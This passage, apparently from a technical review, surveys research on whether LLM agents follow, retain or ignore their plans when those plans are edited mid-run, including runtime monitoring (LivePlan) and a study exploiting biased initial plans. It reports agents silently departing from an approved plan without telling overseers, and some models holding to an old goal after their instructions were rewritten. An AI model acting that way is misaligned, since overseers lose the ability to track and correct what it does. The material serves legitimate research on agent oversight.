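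Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) found a less encouraging result in *ToolRobustBench*, which tested single tool calls. They altered tool descriptions, user requests, returned results and running conditions across 15,456 test cases. The seven models were weakest when the returned results were altered. The two findings are compatible because an agent partway through a longer task can run another search, while an agent interpreting a single altered result has no other evidence.

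Agents can also fail to use an observation that is true and valuable. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, which has everyday tasks such as managing email, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation in 97.54% of runs for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but called that command in only 0.53%.

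Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents mostly look for information they expect and rarely change their strategy when they find something else. In Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution, it used the solution about 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. On AppWorld, that share stayed near zero at every effort level.

This looks like an agent following its plan despite new evidence. But the experimenters did not edit any plans, so a habit from training could explain the result equally well. Some agents might also avoid a ready-made solution because using it looks like cheating. In the two-by-two design, all three explanations predict that the observation will have little effect on the agent's action, but only plan-following predicts that changing the plan will change the action.

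### Reading a silent correction after a plan edit

In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, agents reached the correct answer in 87.5% of judged runs. In 54.8% of judged runs, or about 63% of the correct ones, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Counting only the runs in which the agent mentioned the problem would therefore have missed most of the runs in which it overcame the problem.

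The same thing could happen after a plan edit. Suppose someone deletes the price lookup from the hotel plan, and the agent looks up the prices anyway without comment. The agent may have repaired the plan, or it may never have used it. It may also have gone back to the user's request and worked out the next step from there, without comparing that step with the plan.

An explicit comment is more informative, since an agent that writes "the plan leaves out prices" has read the edited plan. But a missing comment is poor evidence that the agent overlooked an edit if more than half of the runs can overcome a false tool result without mentioning it. This comparison is only approximate, because a plan and a tool result are different kinds of text, and an agent may be more or less willing to remark on a mistake in its own plan.

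If the surrounding tool calls show that the agent started on the edited plan and then abandoned it, the edit had some effect. A silent correction also matters for oversight, because a person who reads only the agent's written updates would not learn that it had left the approved plan.

### Edited results that contradict the original input

*Breaking the Chain* creates a conflict between a model's intermediate work and the input it came from. The experimenters used tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate work into the final answer, so they knew exactly how each edit should change the answer. In one example, the model has to find the result of this function when x is 3:

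```
y = x + 1
return y * 2
```

The model correctly writes that y is 4 and answers 8. The experimenters then change the written value to 7, leave the code unchanged, and have the model give the final answer again. The model is following the edited work if it answers 14 and the code if it still answers 8.

They tested twelve open-weight models on four benchmarks. Besides running code, the models graded chemistry answers with a checklist, judged claims from answers to supporting questions, and checked statements by writing a query over a table. The main measures are:

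```
F_ID     = share of cases where the original answer matches
           the model's own intermediate work
F_Strong = share of cases where that is true and the new answer
           also matches the edited work
Gap      = F_ID − F_Strong
```

A large gap means the answers agreed with the intermediate work until someone changed it. Averaged over the twelve models, the gap was 18 percentage points for grading, 24 for fact-checking, 24 for code and 7 for tables. For tables, the models' original answers often didn't match their own queries, which left less agreement to lose, so the small gap is not a sign of success.

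The models seemed to rely most on the edited work when they had no easy way to get the answer from the input. Without the checklist, their grading accuracy averaged only 27%, and the three largest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. With code, a capable model can ignore the written value of y and run the function itself. Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, was consistent with its own work on 74% of code problems but followed the edited work on 17%. A plan edit may likewise have less effect on a capable agent if the request and the tool results already show what to do.

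The models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one. This could make an agent's plan hard to repair, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The experimenters introduced mistakes where the model's original work was right and made corrections where it was wrong, so the corrections probably involved harder problems.

Since a model might reasonably treat the altered text as an error, the experimenters also tried giving it explicit instructions. In a detailed instruction, they warned the model that someone might have altered the intermediate work and told it to prioritize that work over the original input. In a stronger version, they called the intermediate work "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", to be followed even against common sense. They also trained two models on pairs of answers, rewarding the answer that followed the edit over the one that ignored it.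 The table shows F_Strong as a percentage.

| Model and task | No added instruction | Detailed instruction | Strongest instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, grading | 52 | 62 | 63 | 73 |
| Qwen3-8B, fact-checking | 31 | 31 | 21 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B, tables | 19 | 18 | 19 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 30 | 30 | 30 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grading | 27 | 21 | 17 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fact-checking | 26 | 28 | 35 | 29 |
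| Llama-3.1-8B, tables | 17 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 22 | 25 | 25 | 34 |

Stronger wording helped in some cases and hurt in others. Training helped more reliably but didn't solve the problem. On fact-checking, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% while F_Strong fell slightly, so the model got better at the task without getting better at following edits.

Having the model pass its intermediate work to a tool for the last calculation, as in the test mentioned earlier, had a much larger effect. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases across the eight models. The main exceptions were small models on the grading task, where the gap was 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B.

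*Breaking the Chain* attributes much of the original gap to how hard it is to work out the answer from the edited text. On the code task, the tool also stopped capable models from substituting an answer they had computed from the function. But the prompt told the models to use the tool and not to calculate the result, so they mainly had to copy the edited work accurately. The low gaps show that a model will usually pass on an altered result when told to, which is easier than choosing between a plan and contrary evidence.

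The experimenters also switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning, and in the tests without a tool every model had to answer immediately after the edited text. An agent that reasons before its next call might apply the edit more accurately, or might notice the contradiction and undo the edit.

The practical way for an overseer to ensure that an edit takes effect is to have software carry out the edited step, much as ReWOO runs its list of calls. The software will then follow the edit even if a later observation shows it was a mistake.

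## How long does a plan go on influencing tool calls?

In most of the experiments so far, the agent chose its next action soon after reading the edited text. In a long run, dozens of tool results may come between the plan and the steps it describes.

Mehta and Datta found that, in one family of models, the effect of having a plan in the history shrank by about three-quarters after a single action. A study of biased plans seems to conflict with this, because a bias that survived the first round of feedback usually lasted to the final decision. The two results are probably compatible, because the first experiment measured what the plan's text adds to the rest of the history, while the second also counted what the plan had led the agent to do.

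### Replay pairing

Mehta and Datta ran their main test in ALFWorld, the household text game, where the agent acts through commands such as "go to", "pick up" and "heat". Their method, replay pairing, works as follows:

1. Near the start of a run, a message asks the agent to list the actions it will take, in order, and the agent replies with a plan. The request and the reply together are the plan exchange.
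2. The agent continues the task with the exchange in its history. Before each action, the experimenters record the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer of the network has computed by that point.
3. The experimenters build a second history with the same observations, thoughts and actions but without the plan exchange. They give it to the model, record the hidden state before each action, and discard the model's reply.
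4. They compare the two hidden states.

The comparison uses cosine distance:

```
contrast(s, ℓ) = 1 − cos( h_A(s, ℓ), h_B(s, ℓ) )
```

Here h_A and h_B are the hidden states before action s at layer ℓ, with and without the plan exchange. The contrast is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The two histories are identical before the exchange, and the contrast there was below 10⁻⁸, so the replay itself added almost no difference. With Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks, the contrast averaged 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. With Llama-3.1-8B on 20 tasks, it fell similarly, from 0.382 to 0.068. For the 70B model, the fall was about the same across all six types of household task and for short and long plans.

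### Why a smaller contrast doesn't show forgetting

The second history never includes the plan, so the experiment can't show that a plan the model has read no longer influences its tool calls.

The plan's content also enters the second history as the agent acts. Suppose the plan is to take an egg from the fridge and heat it in the microwave. After one action, both histories contain the agent's thought that it needs an egg to heat and its command to go to the fridge, and the model can work out most of the plan from these. The contrast can therefore fall because the second history has gained the plan's content, even if the plan in the first history has as much influence as before.

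In earlier HotpotQA runs, the agent wrote its plan and first action in the same message. Replaying that message put the whole plan into the history that was supposed to lack it, so Mehta and Datta excluded those runs from their evidence.

The histories also differ in length, in the position of every later word and in the flow of the conversation. Before the first action, the plan exchange is the newest part of one history and is absent from the other. An unrelated exchange, such as a request for a recipe followed by the recipe, might also produce a large contrast that shrinks as more shared text follows. A sham plan or filler text of the same length would test this, but Mehta and Datta did not include either control.

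The contrast also doesn't show how often the plan changed an action. Mehta and Datta examined 31 runs that a judge model scored as poorly aligned with the plan. On average, the contrast first fell below 0.05 about four and a half steps before the first action that the judge labeled a deviation. This drop could be an early warning, but the contrast usually falls quickly, so the drop would come before most later events even if they were unrelated.

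Rapid fading isn't universal. For Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before acting, tested on 15 tasks, the contrast grew during the run to about 0.13. That is still small beside Llama's 0.453, and the Qwen3 runs were longer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of run length.

### Keeping the plan and discarding the rest

Mehta and Datta also tested the effect of removing most of an agent's history, as might happen when a long run no longer fits in the model's context. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four conditions.

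| What the agent kept | Successful runs (of 150) |
|---|---|
| Full history | 85 (56.7%) |
| System prompt and four latest messages | 33 (22.0%) |
| The same, plus the plan exchange | 31 (20.7%) |
| The same, plus occasional plan reminders | 37 (24.7%) |

Keeping the plan did not make up for losing the rest. This makes sense because a plan step such as "heat the egg" doesn't record whether the agent has already heated the egg or where it left it. But no condition removed only the plan, so the fall to 22.0% can't be attributed to losing the plan. Mehta and Datta also lack the results for individual tasks, so they give no margins of error.

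In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents on 100 software repairs and deleted different parts of the record separately, leaving the two most recent turns intact. The deleted reasoning included plans for later actions.

| Deleted from older turns | Mini-SWE-agent: tasks solved | Trae agent: tasks solved | Change in median run length |
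|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6 | 74.6 | – |
| All reasoning | 74 | 72 | +11% and −4% |
| All tool outputs | 69 | 70 | +19% and +73% |
| Reasoning, tool calls and outputs | 59 | 43 | +98% and up to the 200-turn limit |

Of these deletions, only the last significantly reduced the number of tasks solved. The agents could do without their old reasoning, including old plans, as long as they could still see their past actions and the results. Consistent with this, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that limiting the context made success fall faster as the number of dependent steps grew.

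An agent may replace deleted text, though. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted older reasoning, the agents wrote up to twice as much per turn. In tests that deleted a random share of the tool outputs, the agents retrieved deleted file contents again 1.5 to 5 times as often as contents they still had. Success after a deletion therefore doesn't prove that the deleted text was unnecessary, since an agent that succeeds without its old plan may have written a new one.

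### Biased plans that outlast feedback

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, tracked biased plans from round to round. They gave GPT-5.1 agents 112 tasks, such as judging whether a financial product suited a cautious investor. Material supplied with each task biased the agent towards one conclusion, and the agent's tools could return evidence against that conclusion. The agent could revise its plan after each tool result. Some agents relied on the tool results alone, while others also criticised their own work or checked outside sources.

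The first round of feedback reversed 46% of the biased directions, the second reversed 13% of those that remained, and the third reversed 7% of the rest. About 44% were therefore still biased after three rounds, which matches the 43.5% of runs that ended in the biased decision. Zang and colleagues call this pattern initialization anchoring.

The reversal rates could fall even if no individual bias becomes harder to reverse. Suppose that feedback is equally strong in every round, but half the biases are easy to reverse (an 88% chance each round) and half are hard (4%). The first round would reverse 46% of the biases, the second 13% of those left and the third 5%, because few easy cases would remain after the first round.

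To separate these explanations, Zang and colleagues forced the biased direction to survive one chosen round, then let the run continue normally. Doing this in the first round raised the share of biased final decisions by 29.9 percentage points, compared with 9.0 in the second round and 3.8 in the third. In the invented example, blocking the first round would add only about 2.5 points, because the second round would catch most of the easy cases. The observed effect was much larger, which is good evidence that surviving a round makes a bias more durable. Replacing the biased direction with a corrected one also had its largest effect in the first round, where it reduced the share of biased final decisions by 13.7 points.

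The material also had less effect the later it arrived, though the effect was still substantial after the third round. It led to the biased decision in 43.5% of runs when the agent had it before planning, and in 38.7%, 34.4% and 29.9% when it arrived after the first, second and third rounds. In every case, the same number of feedback rounds followed its arrival.

The closest thing to a plan edit in this study was a test of four versions of the initial plan, with the same supplied material, first observation and feedback mechanism.

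| Initial plan | Bias reversed in the first round (%) | Biased final decision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the opposite conclusion | 89.5 | 6.0 |
| Neutral | 69.0 | 17.3 |
| Mildly biased | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| Strongly biased | 52.0 | 37.4 |

A mildly biased plan raised the rate of biased decisions by about 28 points compared with a neutral plan. The material was present in both cases, so the plan itself had an effect, which lasted to the end of the run. The strongly biased plan had less effect, probably because it ignored the user's criteria and so conflicted more obviously with the task. A modest plan edit that suits the task may likewise last longer than a drastic one.

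This persistence also depended on what the agent saw next. The biased decision was the outcome in 58.8% of runs when the first observations contained no contrary evidence, but in only 18.3% when they contained all the contrary evidence available from the tools.

### The plan's text and its consequences

In replay pairing, both histories contain the same thoughts, actions and observations, so anything the plan contributed through them cancels out. The comparison measures only the extra effect of exchanging the plan, which is close to the text route in the earlier causal diagram. Zang and colleagues let the initial plan change the agent's later thoughts, tool calls and revised plans, so their results include every route after the first observation. A plan's text could therefore matter less with each step while its consequences remain in the record and continue to influence the agent.

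If this is right, changing the record should weaken an old plan's influence. Zang and colleagues tried two such changes:

- With a shortened history, which contained only the task and the previous round, biased decisions fell from 43.5% to 30.7%.
- With a neutralised history, which kept the full sequence but replaced earlier planning and feedback that supported the bias, they fell to 27.2%.

The second result is especially useful because the agent still had a long history, so the content of the record must have mattered. Some bias remained, but the agent could have picked it up again from the supplied material, which was still part of the task.

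A third test removed the agent's earlier conclusions from its record. After every round, a small model reduced the history to completed steps, remaining steps, tool calls and evidence. In two sets of runs with more persistent biases, this lowered the share of biased decisions from 82% to 35% and from 73% to 28%. These results are preliminary, and some of the drop may be due to the history being shorter.

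Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from ordinary tasks. They examined moments in a run where the agent had worked out a plan, constraint or conclusion. The agent later reworked this information, reasoned further or replanned in 67.3% of the 52 cases where the information existed only in its reasoning, compared with 36.2% of 213 other cases where no such information existed only there. When they compared moments within the same task, the difference was about 20 percentage points, with a wide interval of 1 to 37.

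In one office task, keeping only the latest reasoning gave the same score as keeping all of it (0.872), while deleting all of it lowered the score to 0.675. The latest reasoning apparently included whatever the agent still needed from earlier reasoning. An old plan could likewise keep influencing tool calls if a recent thought restates it.

A long record may also encourage an agent to keep doing the same thing, even when the record's content is irrelevant. *MOON* (2026) studied agents that navigate through scenes using images. After leaving the correct route, these agents should nearly always have turned, but they continued forward 48.1% of the time with their history available and 10.9% of the time when it was cleared. Shuffling the history, or replacing it with one from a different scene, left the average close to 48.1%. Some of what looks like a plan's lasting influence could be this kind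 of inertia, although the neutralised histories suggest that content matters more for agents that work with text.

A direct test would change one agent's plan, its record of earlier thoughts, or both, late in a run. If the plan's consequences matter more than its text, changing only the plan should have little effect on the next call, and changing the record should have a larger effect. No published study seems to have done this.

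### Early and late edits

Suppose the hotel plan says to choose the highest-rated hotel, and someone changes it to the cheapest. If the change comes just after the agent writes the plan, nothing else in the history supports the old rule. If it comes ten steps later, the agent may have already compared the ratings, written that Hotel North is the best choice and fetched its address. Those steps are still in the history, so the agent could request to book Hotel North because of its earlier choice, even if it has read the new rule.

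*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested a late edit to a goal, which is broader than a plan. Agents managed a simulated stock portfolio for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit. The experimenters then rewrote the original system prompt to make the goal minimising emissions, left the history in place and ran another 10 steps. The GPT and Gemini models they tested reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept to the old one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched. A late edit can override a contrary history, but this depends heavily on the model.

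In a related test, newer models took over portfolios from GPT-4o-mini, which had kept pursuing an environmental goal after the instructions called for profit. Most recognised the correct goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Whether an experimenter concluded that they had switched goals completely would therefore depend on whether they looked only at new purchases or at the whole portfolio. A late plan edit could produce the same discrepancy, since it can change the next call without undoing earlier ones.

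Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, varied the timing itself. They left a piece of information out of each task and supplied it at one of five points in the run. On a benchmark of short tool-use tasks, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded depended strongly on when the agent learned a missing detail of the goal:

| When the agent learned the detail | Chance of success |
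|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 70% or 90% | 0.39 |
| Never | 0.40 |

Missing information about which data to use lost its value more gradually the later the agent received it. The result for goals came from only 18 combinations of task and model, and it didn't hold everywhere. On software repairs, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised the figure from 0.46 to 0.71. On a set of office tasks, timing made no clear difference, but the agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions.

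Task success also can't show whether an agent ignored late information, because an agent that failed may have accepted the correction but had too few actions left, or no way to undo what it had done. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It forked coding runs at nine points and changed the workspace, the goal or the available evidence in one branch. Its main score mostly counts cases where the agent succeeded both with and without the change. For GPT-6 Astra, this score was 20 points lower for the three latest forks than for the three earliest, while for GLM-5.3-Flash it was 3 points higher. Late changes aren't harder for every agent, at least by this measure.

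None of these studies edited the same plan at several points in a run, so they can't show whether the switching effects in *The Default Trap* would also occur later. An experimenter could test this by forking each run at early, middle and late points and making the same kind of edit to a step the agent hasn't reached. Each fork needs its own control branches, because the agent's default may change as its history grows. Comparing the first relevant call after each edit is fairer than comparing final results, since a late edit leaves the agent fewer actions in which to respond.

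## What happens to a whole run when its plan is changed?

*From Plan to Action*, the bug-repair study by Liu and colleagues that supplied several of the earlier examples of plan edits, examined 21,120 whole runs. Changing the plan often affected whether the agent fixed the bug. But agents frequently kept performing steps that the experimenters had removed, and some of the largest drops in success had little to do with following a plan.

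### Measuring compliance over a whole run

The study ran SWE-agent with four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small), mainly on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The eight settings were the standard plan, no plan, and the six variations described earlier. Software labelled each action as navigation, reproduction, patching, validation or something outside the plan, such as running the repository's existing tests.

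Liu and colleagues then scored each run against whichever plan the agent had received:

```
Phase compliance = planned phases that occur in the run
                   / all planned phases

Order compliance = largest number of planned phases whose first
                   occurrences are in the planned order
                   / all planned phases

Phase fidelity   = all planned phases
                   / (planned phases + unplanned types of phase that occur)

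Plan compliance  = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)
```

In one of their examples, the agent tried to reproduce the bug at step 1, began reading the relevant files only at step 5, patched the code at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. All four phases occurred, so phase compliance is 1. The plan puts navigation (reading the relevant files) first, followed by reproduction, patching and validation. The last three are in the right order, but navigation is late, so order compliance is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, phase fidelity is 1 and the overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

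Another agent went from navigation to patching and submitted the patch without reproducing the bug or validating the fix. Its phase compliance and order compliance are both 2/4, which gives an overall score of about 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers two of the three components, so an omission reduces the overall score more than a change of order does.

A high score doesn't show that the plan influenced the run. Suppose the experimenters delete the reproduction phase from the plan and the agent carries out all four phases anyway. It completes the three remaining planned phases in order and adds one unplanned phase, so its phase fidelity is 3/4 and its overall score is again 0.91, even though it ignored the deletion. To find out what an edit did, an experimenter has to compare the phases that occur under different plans.

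### Removing, adding and reordering phases

With no plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases. GPT-5 mini followed a similar routine but often skipped reproduction, while the two DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched. All four models fixed fewer bugs than with the standard plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose own routines resembled the plan, and larger for the DeepSeek models.

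When the plan left out only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often still reproduced the bug, but less consistently than with no plan, and their success fell notably. A plan with a missing step apparently acts as a weak instruction to skip that step. An agent with no plan can follow its own routine, including the tests it has learned to write, but an incomplete plan may partly displace that routine.

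An incomplete plan can do more harm than no plan. Removing the whole plan hurt GPT-5 mini's performance only a little, but removing just the validation phase hurt it much more, because the model relied on that phase to catch bad patches. People editing plans therefore can't assume that deleting one step will have a smaller effect than deleting the whole plan.

Adding a phase to the plan helped little. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran the repository's existing tests without being told to, so a plan that called for these tests made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs with this plan. Liu and colleagues suggest that long test output early in the run distracted the model from finding the bug. If so, following the edited plan hurt the agent by changing what it observed.

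The reordered plan put patching the code before writing a test that reproduced the bug. Devstral-small mostly kept the old order. Its order compliance was 0.75 on the bugs it fixed, the same score an agent would get by following the standard plan and ignoring the change. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as the new plan required, but it also did this when it had no plan. As with the hotel prices, acting in line with the plan is weak evidence that the plan caused the action.

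DeepSeek-V3 fixed 196 bugs with the reordered plan and 191 with the standard one. This small gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues kept only the problems that an agent either always solved or never solved in three runs of the standard plan, which left between 287 and 401 problems per model. On this subset, DeepSeek-V3's success rate was 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the reordered one.

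The same check removed most of the apparent benefits of having no plan. Agents with no plan solved 96 problems (counting each model separately) that they had not solved with the standard plan, but the model had failed only 31 of these in all three standard runs. Even those 31 may include some luck, since an agent that solves a problem one time in ten will usually fail it three times in a row. In the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then waste effort trying to pass it.

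### Tool calls that stopped working

When the plan left out the reproduction step, DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls on 349 problems, about 70% of the total. It wrote the calls as ordinary text, which SWE-agent couldn't run, and the runs ended after repeated errors. When the plan instead gained a final step for summarizing the changes, the model produced malformed calls on 413 problems.

A summary comes after the repair is finished, so adding this step to the plan gives an agent no reason to search for the bug or patch it differently. DeepSeek-R1's success rate still fell sharply, while the other three models were nearly unaffected. Many of DeepSeek-R1's runs had broken down, so the drop alone doesn't show that it depended heavily on the exact steps of its plan.

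The errors also distort the compliance scores, because a run that ends early never reaches the later phases. With validation removed from the plan, DeepSeek-R1 completed an average of 55% of the planned phases in runs that fixed the bug and 20% in runs that didn't. Much of that gap could come from broken tool calls that lowered both compliance and success.

If the edits caused the errors, the errors are part of the edits' total effect, and a user would want to know about them. But they are not evidence that the agent was carrying out the edited steps. Counting malformed calls as a separate outcome, as Li and colleagues did with errors, would keep them from being mistaken for such evidence.

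### Reminders and advice during a run

Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance and left the other models' compliance about the same. All four models fixed more bugs, and the improvement held on the problems with consistent results. This fits the idea that a plan loses influence as the history grows. However, the study had no sham reminder, so interrupting the agent every five steps with an unrelated message might also have helped. In Mehta and Datta's study, reminders did little to make up for the missing history in household agents that kept only their latest messages.

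A fixed interval is also a crude way to time reminders. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that receives reminders after particular events, such as five file reads in a row or a failure to act on an approved plan. In early experiments, the agent's developers found that reminders worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system that checks each action SWE-agent proposes before it is carried out. If the agent is about to patch before finding the bug, or submit before validating, LivePlan blocks the action and adds advice to the history. If the agent is only spending a long time in one phase, LivePlan lets the action go ahead and then adds advice. After a set number of consecutive blocks, LivePlan lets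 the agent proceed anyway.

They compared it with several alternatives on the Python problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plan only | 21.8 | 13.2 | 52.5 |
| New plan from a stronger model, then a fresh run | 18.8 | 18.2 | 50.4 |
| LivePlan's checks with standard advice | 25.0 | 18.9 | 54.2 |
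| Stronger model's advice every five steps | 28.8 | 26.1 | 54.5 |
| LivePlan with a stronger model's advice | 34.1 | 28.4 | 58.0 |

The full LivePlan system did best, but much of its gain probably came from the stronger model's knowledge. With standard advice, which contained nothing specific to the bug, the gains were 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Even these gains can't be credited entirely to the plan, because LivePlan also intervenes when an agent repeats itself.

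Replacing the whole plan lowered success for two of the three models. The drops were only 2 to 3 points and could be due to chance, but one case shows how a bad plan can make an agent fail. The new plan included a change to a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and stopped without producing a patch, although it had fixed the same bug under the standard plan.

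### From the start of a run to the middle

The eight plan settings in *From Plan to Action* mostly show what happens when an agent has a different plan from the beginning. Some of these results should also apply to mid-run edits. An agent that restores a missing test out of habit at the start of a run will probably do the same halfway through, when its history may also contain the old plan. Whether an edit deletes one step or the whole plan should matter at either point.

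Effect sizes measured by changing the plan at the start probably won't carry over to changes made mid-run. A plan that lacks a reproduction phase from the start can affect every later step, but deleting that phase after the agent has reproduced the bug may change nothing. But deleting the validation phase late could matter as much as deleting it early, because the agent hasn't reached that phase yet. A mid-run test should therefore report which steps the agent had already completed.

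LivePlan is closer to a mid-run change, but it adds advice and blocks actions without changing the original plan. Its results show that someone can usefully redirect an agent partway through a run, but not how an agent would respond to an unannounced change in the plan's text.

### A real plan against shuffled text

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) used a sham plan to test whether a plan's content helps an agent finish its task. The agents handled simulated customer-service requests for an online shop, such as exchanges and cancellations. One group received a plan written for the specific task. The other received a sham plan with the same word count, made by shuffling words from the shop's policy into nonsense, and with the same label identifying it as a task plan.

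Matching runs by model, task and repetition gave 265 pairs from four models and 23 tasks. Agents with the real plan succeeded 7.17 percentage points more often, or in 19 more of the 265 runs. The 90% interval ran from 1.15 to 13.36 points. A conventional 95% interval would reach roughly to zero.

Agents with the sham plan did slightly better than agents with no plan, by 1.89 points (interval −3.45 to 7.09), so there is no sign that its nonsense made the real plan look good by confusing the agents. The result also held when Zhang and colleagues dropped pairs in which a conversation had ended before the agent received its text.

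| Model | Advantage of real plan (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 13.4 | 1.5 to 24.6 |
| Qwen | 13.3 | 5.0 to 21.7 |
| Doubao | 4.3 | −7.2 to 15.9 |
| Kimi | −1.4 | −11.6 to 8.7 |

The average depends heavily on two models, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen. Without either, it is about 5 points and the interval includes zero. The average excludes a fifth model, which never succeeded with or without a plan. The advantage was 13 points on tasks that needed more actions and 2 points on simpler ones. This difference would be expected if plans help agents keep track of long procedures, but it comes from a single split of 23 tasks.

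A larger concern is that some of the advantage may come from advance knowledge of the task contained in the plans. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp. The plan names the tool for most of its steps. It also includes the customer's order of preference for the lamp's power source (AC adapter, battery, then USB), which an agent would normally have to learn from the customer, and it covers what to do if the customer revises the request. Zhang and colleagues have no record of what the plans' author could see.

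The experiment is good evidence that the content of a plan can matter, at least for some models. It doesn't show that agents followed the steps in order, because an agent that used the plan only as a list of useful tools and facts could also have done better. Shuffling the steps while keeping each one readable would test this.

### Advisory and enforced plans

Oota and colleagues measured how often agents followed the order of their own plans, and built software that enforced that order. Their ordinary executor was the ReAct agent described earlier, which has the plan in its context but can ignore it. The table shows the percentage of runs that kept the plan's structure, as a range across three models.

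| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
| WebArena (websites) | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

Agents on WebArena kept to their plans much more often than the others. Oota and colleagues attribute this to shorter plans, but WebArena plans averaged 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about as long as the household ones, and WebArena agents did better even with plans of similar length. The tasks or the way of matching actions to steps must also contribute. Some of the groups with long plans are very small.

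The matching is also uncertain. Two people who judged 100 household runs agreed on 71 of them. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the software's agreement with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34. The decline with length is probably real, but the exact percentages depend on what counts as carrying out a step.

In the enforced designs, software decides which part of the plan the model works on next. The simplest follows a fixed plan in order. Another revises the plan after each step, a third divides the task into subgoals, and a fourth, called search, tries up to four plans from a fresh start and has a judge model choose the best run. The table compares success rates for the fixed plan and whichever enforced design did best.

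| Tasks and model | No plan (%) | Advisory plan (%) | Enforced fixed plan (%) | Best enforced design (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 79.6 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 (subgoals) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 (subgoals) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 (subgoals) |
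| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 (subgoals) |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 58.0 (search) |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 57.7 (search) |
| WebArena, Gemma 4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 37.8 (subgoals) |

Oota and colleagues emphasise the large difference between the advisory plan and the best enforced design, but the designs differ in much more than whether the agent keeps to its plan. Search gets several attempts, and the subgoal design calls the model many more times. Three ordinary ReAct runs with the same judge solved 52.6% of household tasks with DeepSeek-V4, compared with 91.8% for search, but they slightly outperformed search on software repair. Extra attempts therefore explain some but not all of the gain.

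The enforced fixed plan is the fairer test of enforcement, although the agents still weren't carrying out the same plans as in the advisory runs. It helped Gemma 4 a great deal on household tasks, made little difference in several other cases, and lowered DeepSeek-V4's WebArena score by 10 points. Websites are often unpredictable, and a fixed plan can't adapt.

Oota and colleagues didn't score the order of steps in the enforced runs, because the software that dispatches the steps guarantees it. That guarantee is useful if someone needs the steps to happen in order, but the resulting order is no evidence that the model chose to follow the plan. The model might have skipped half the steps if it had been free to. As with ReWOO, editing an enforced plan tests the software more than the model, except for the choices the model still makes within each step.

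The right order also does not guarantee that the agent finishes the plan. On software repair tasks, DeepSeek-V4's subgoal plans averaged 13.7 steps, and the agent completed about two steps before it ran out of actions. Subgoal plans were still its most successful design on those tasks.

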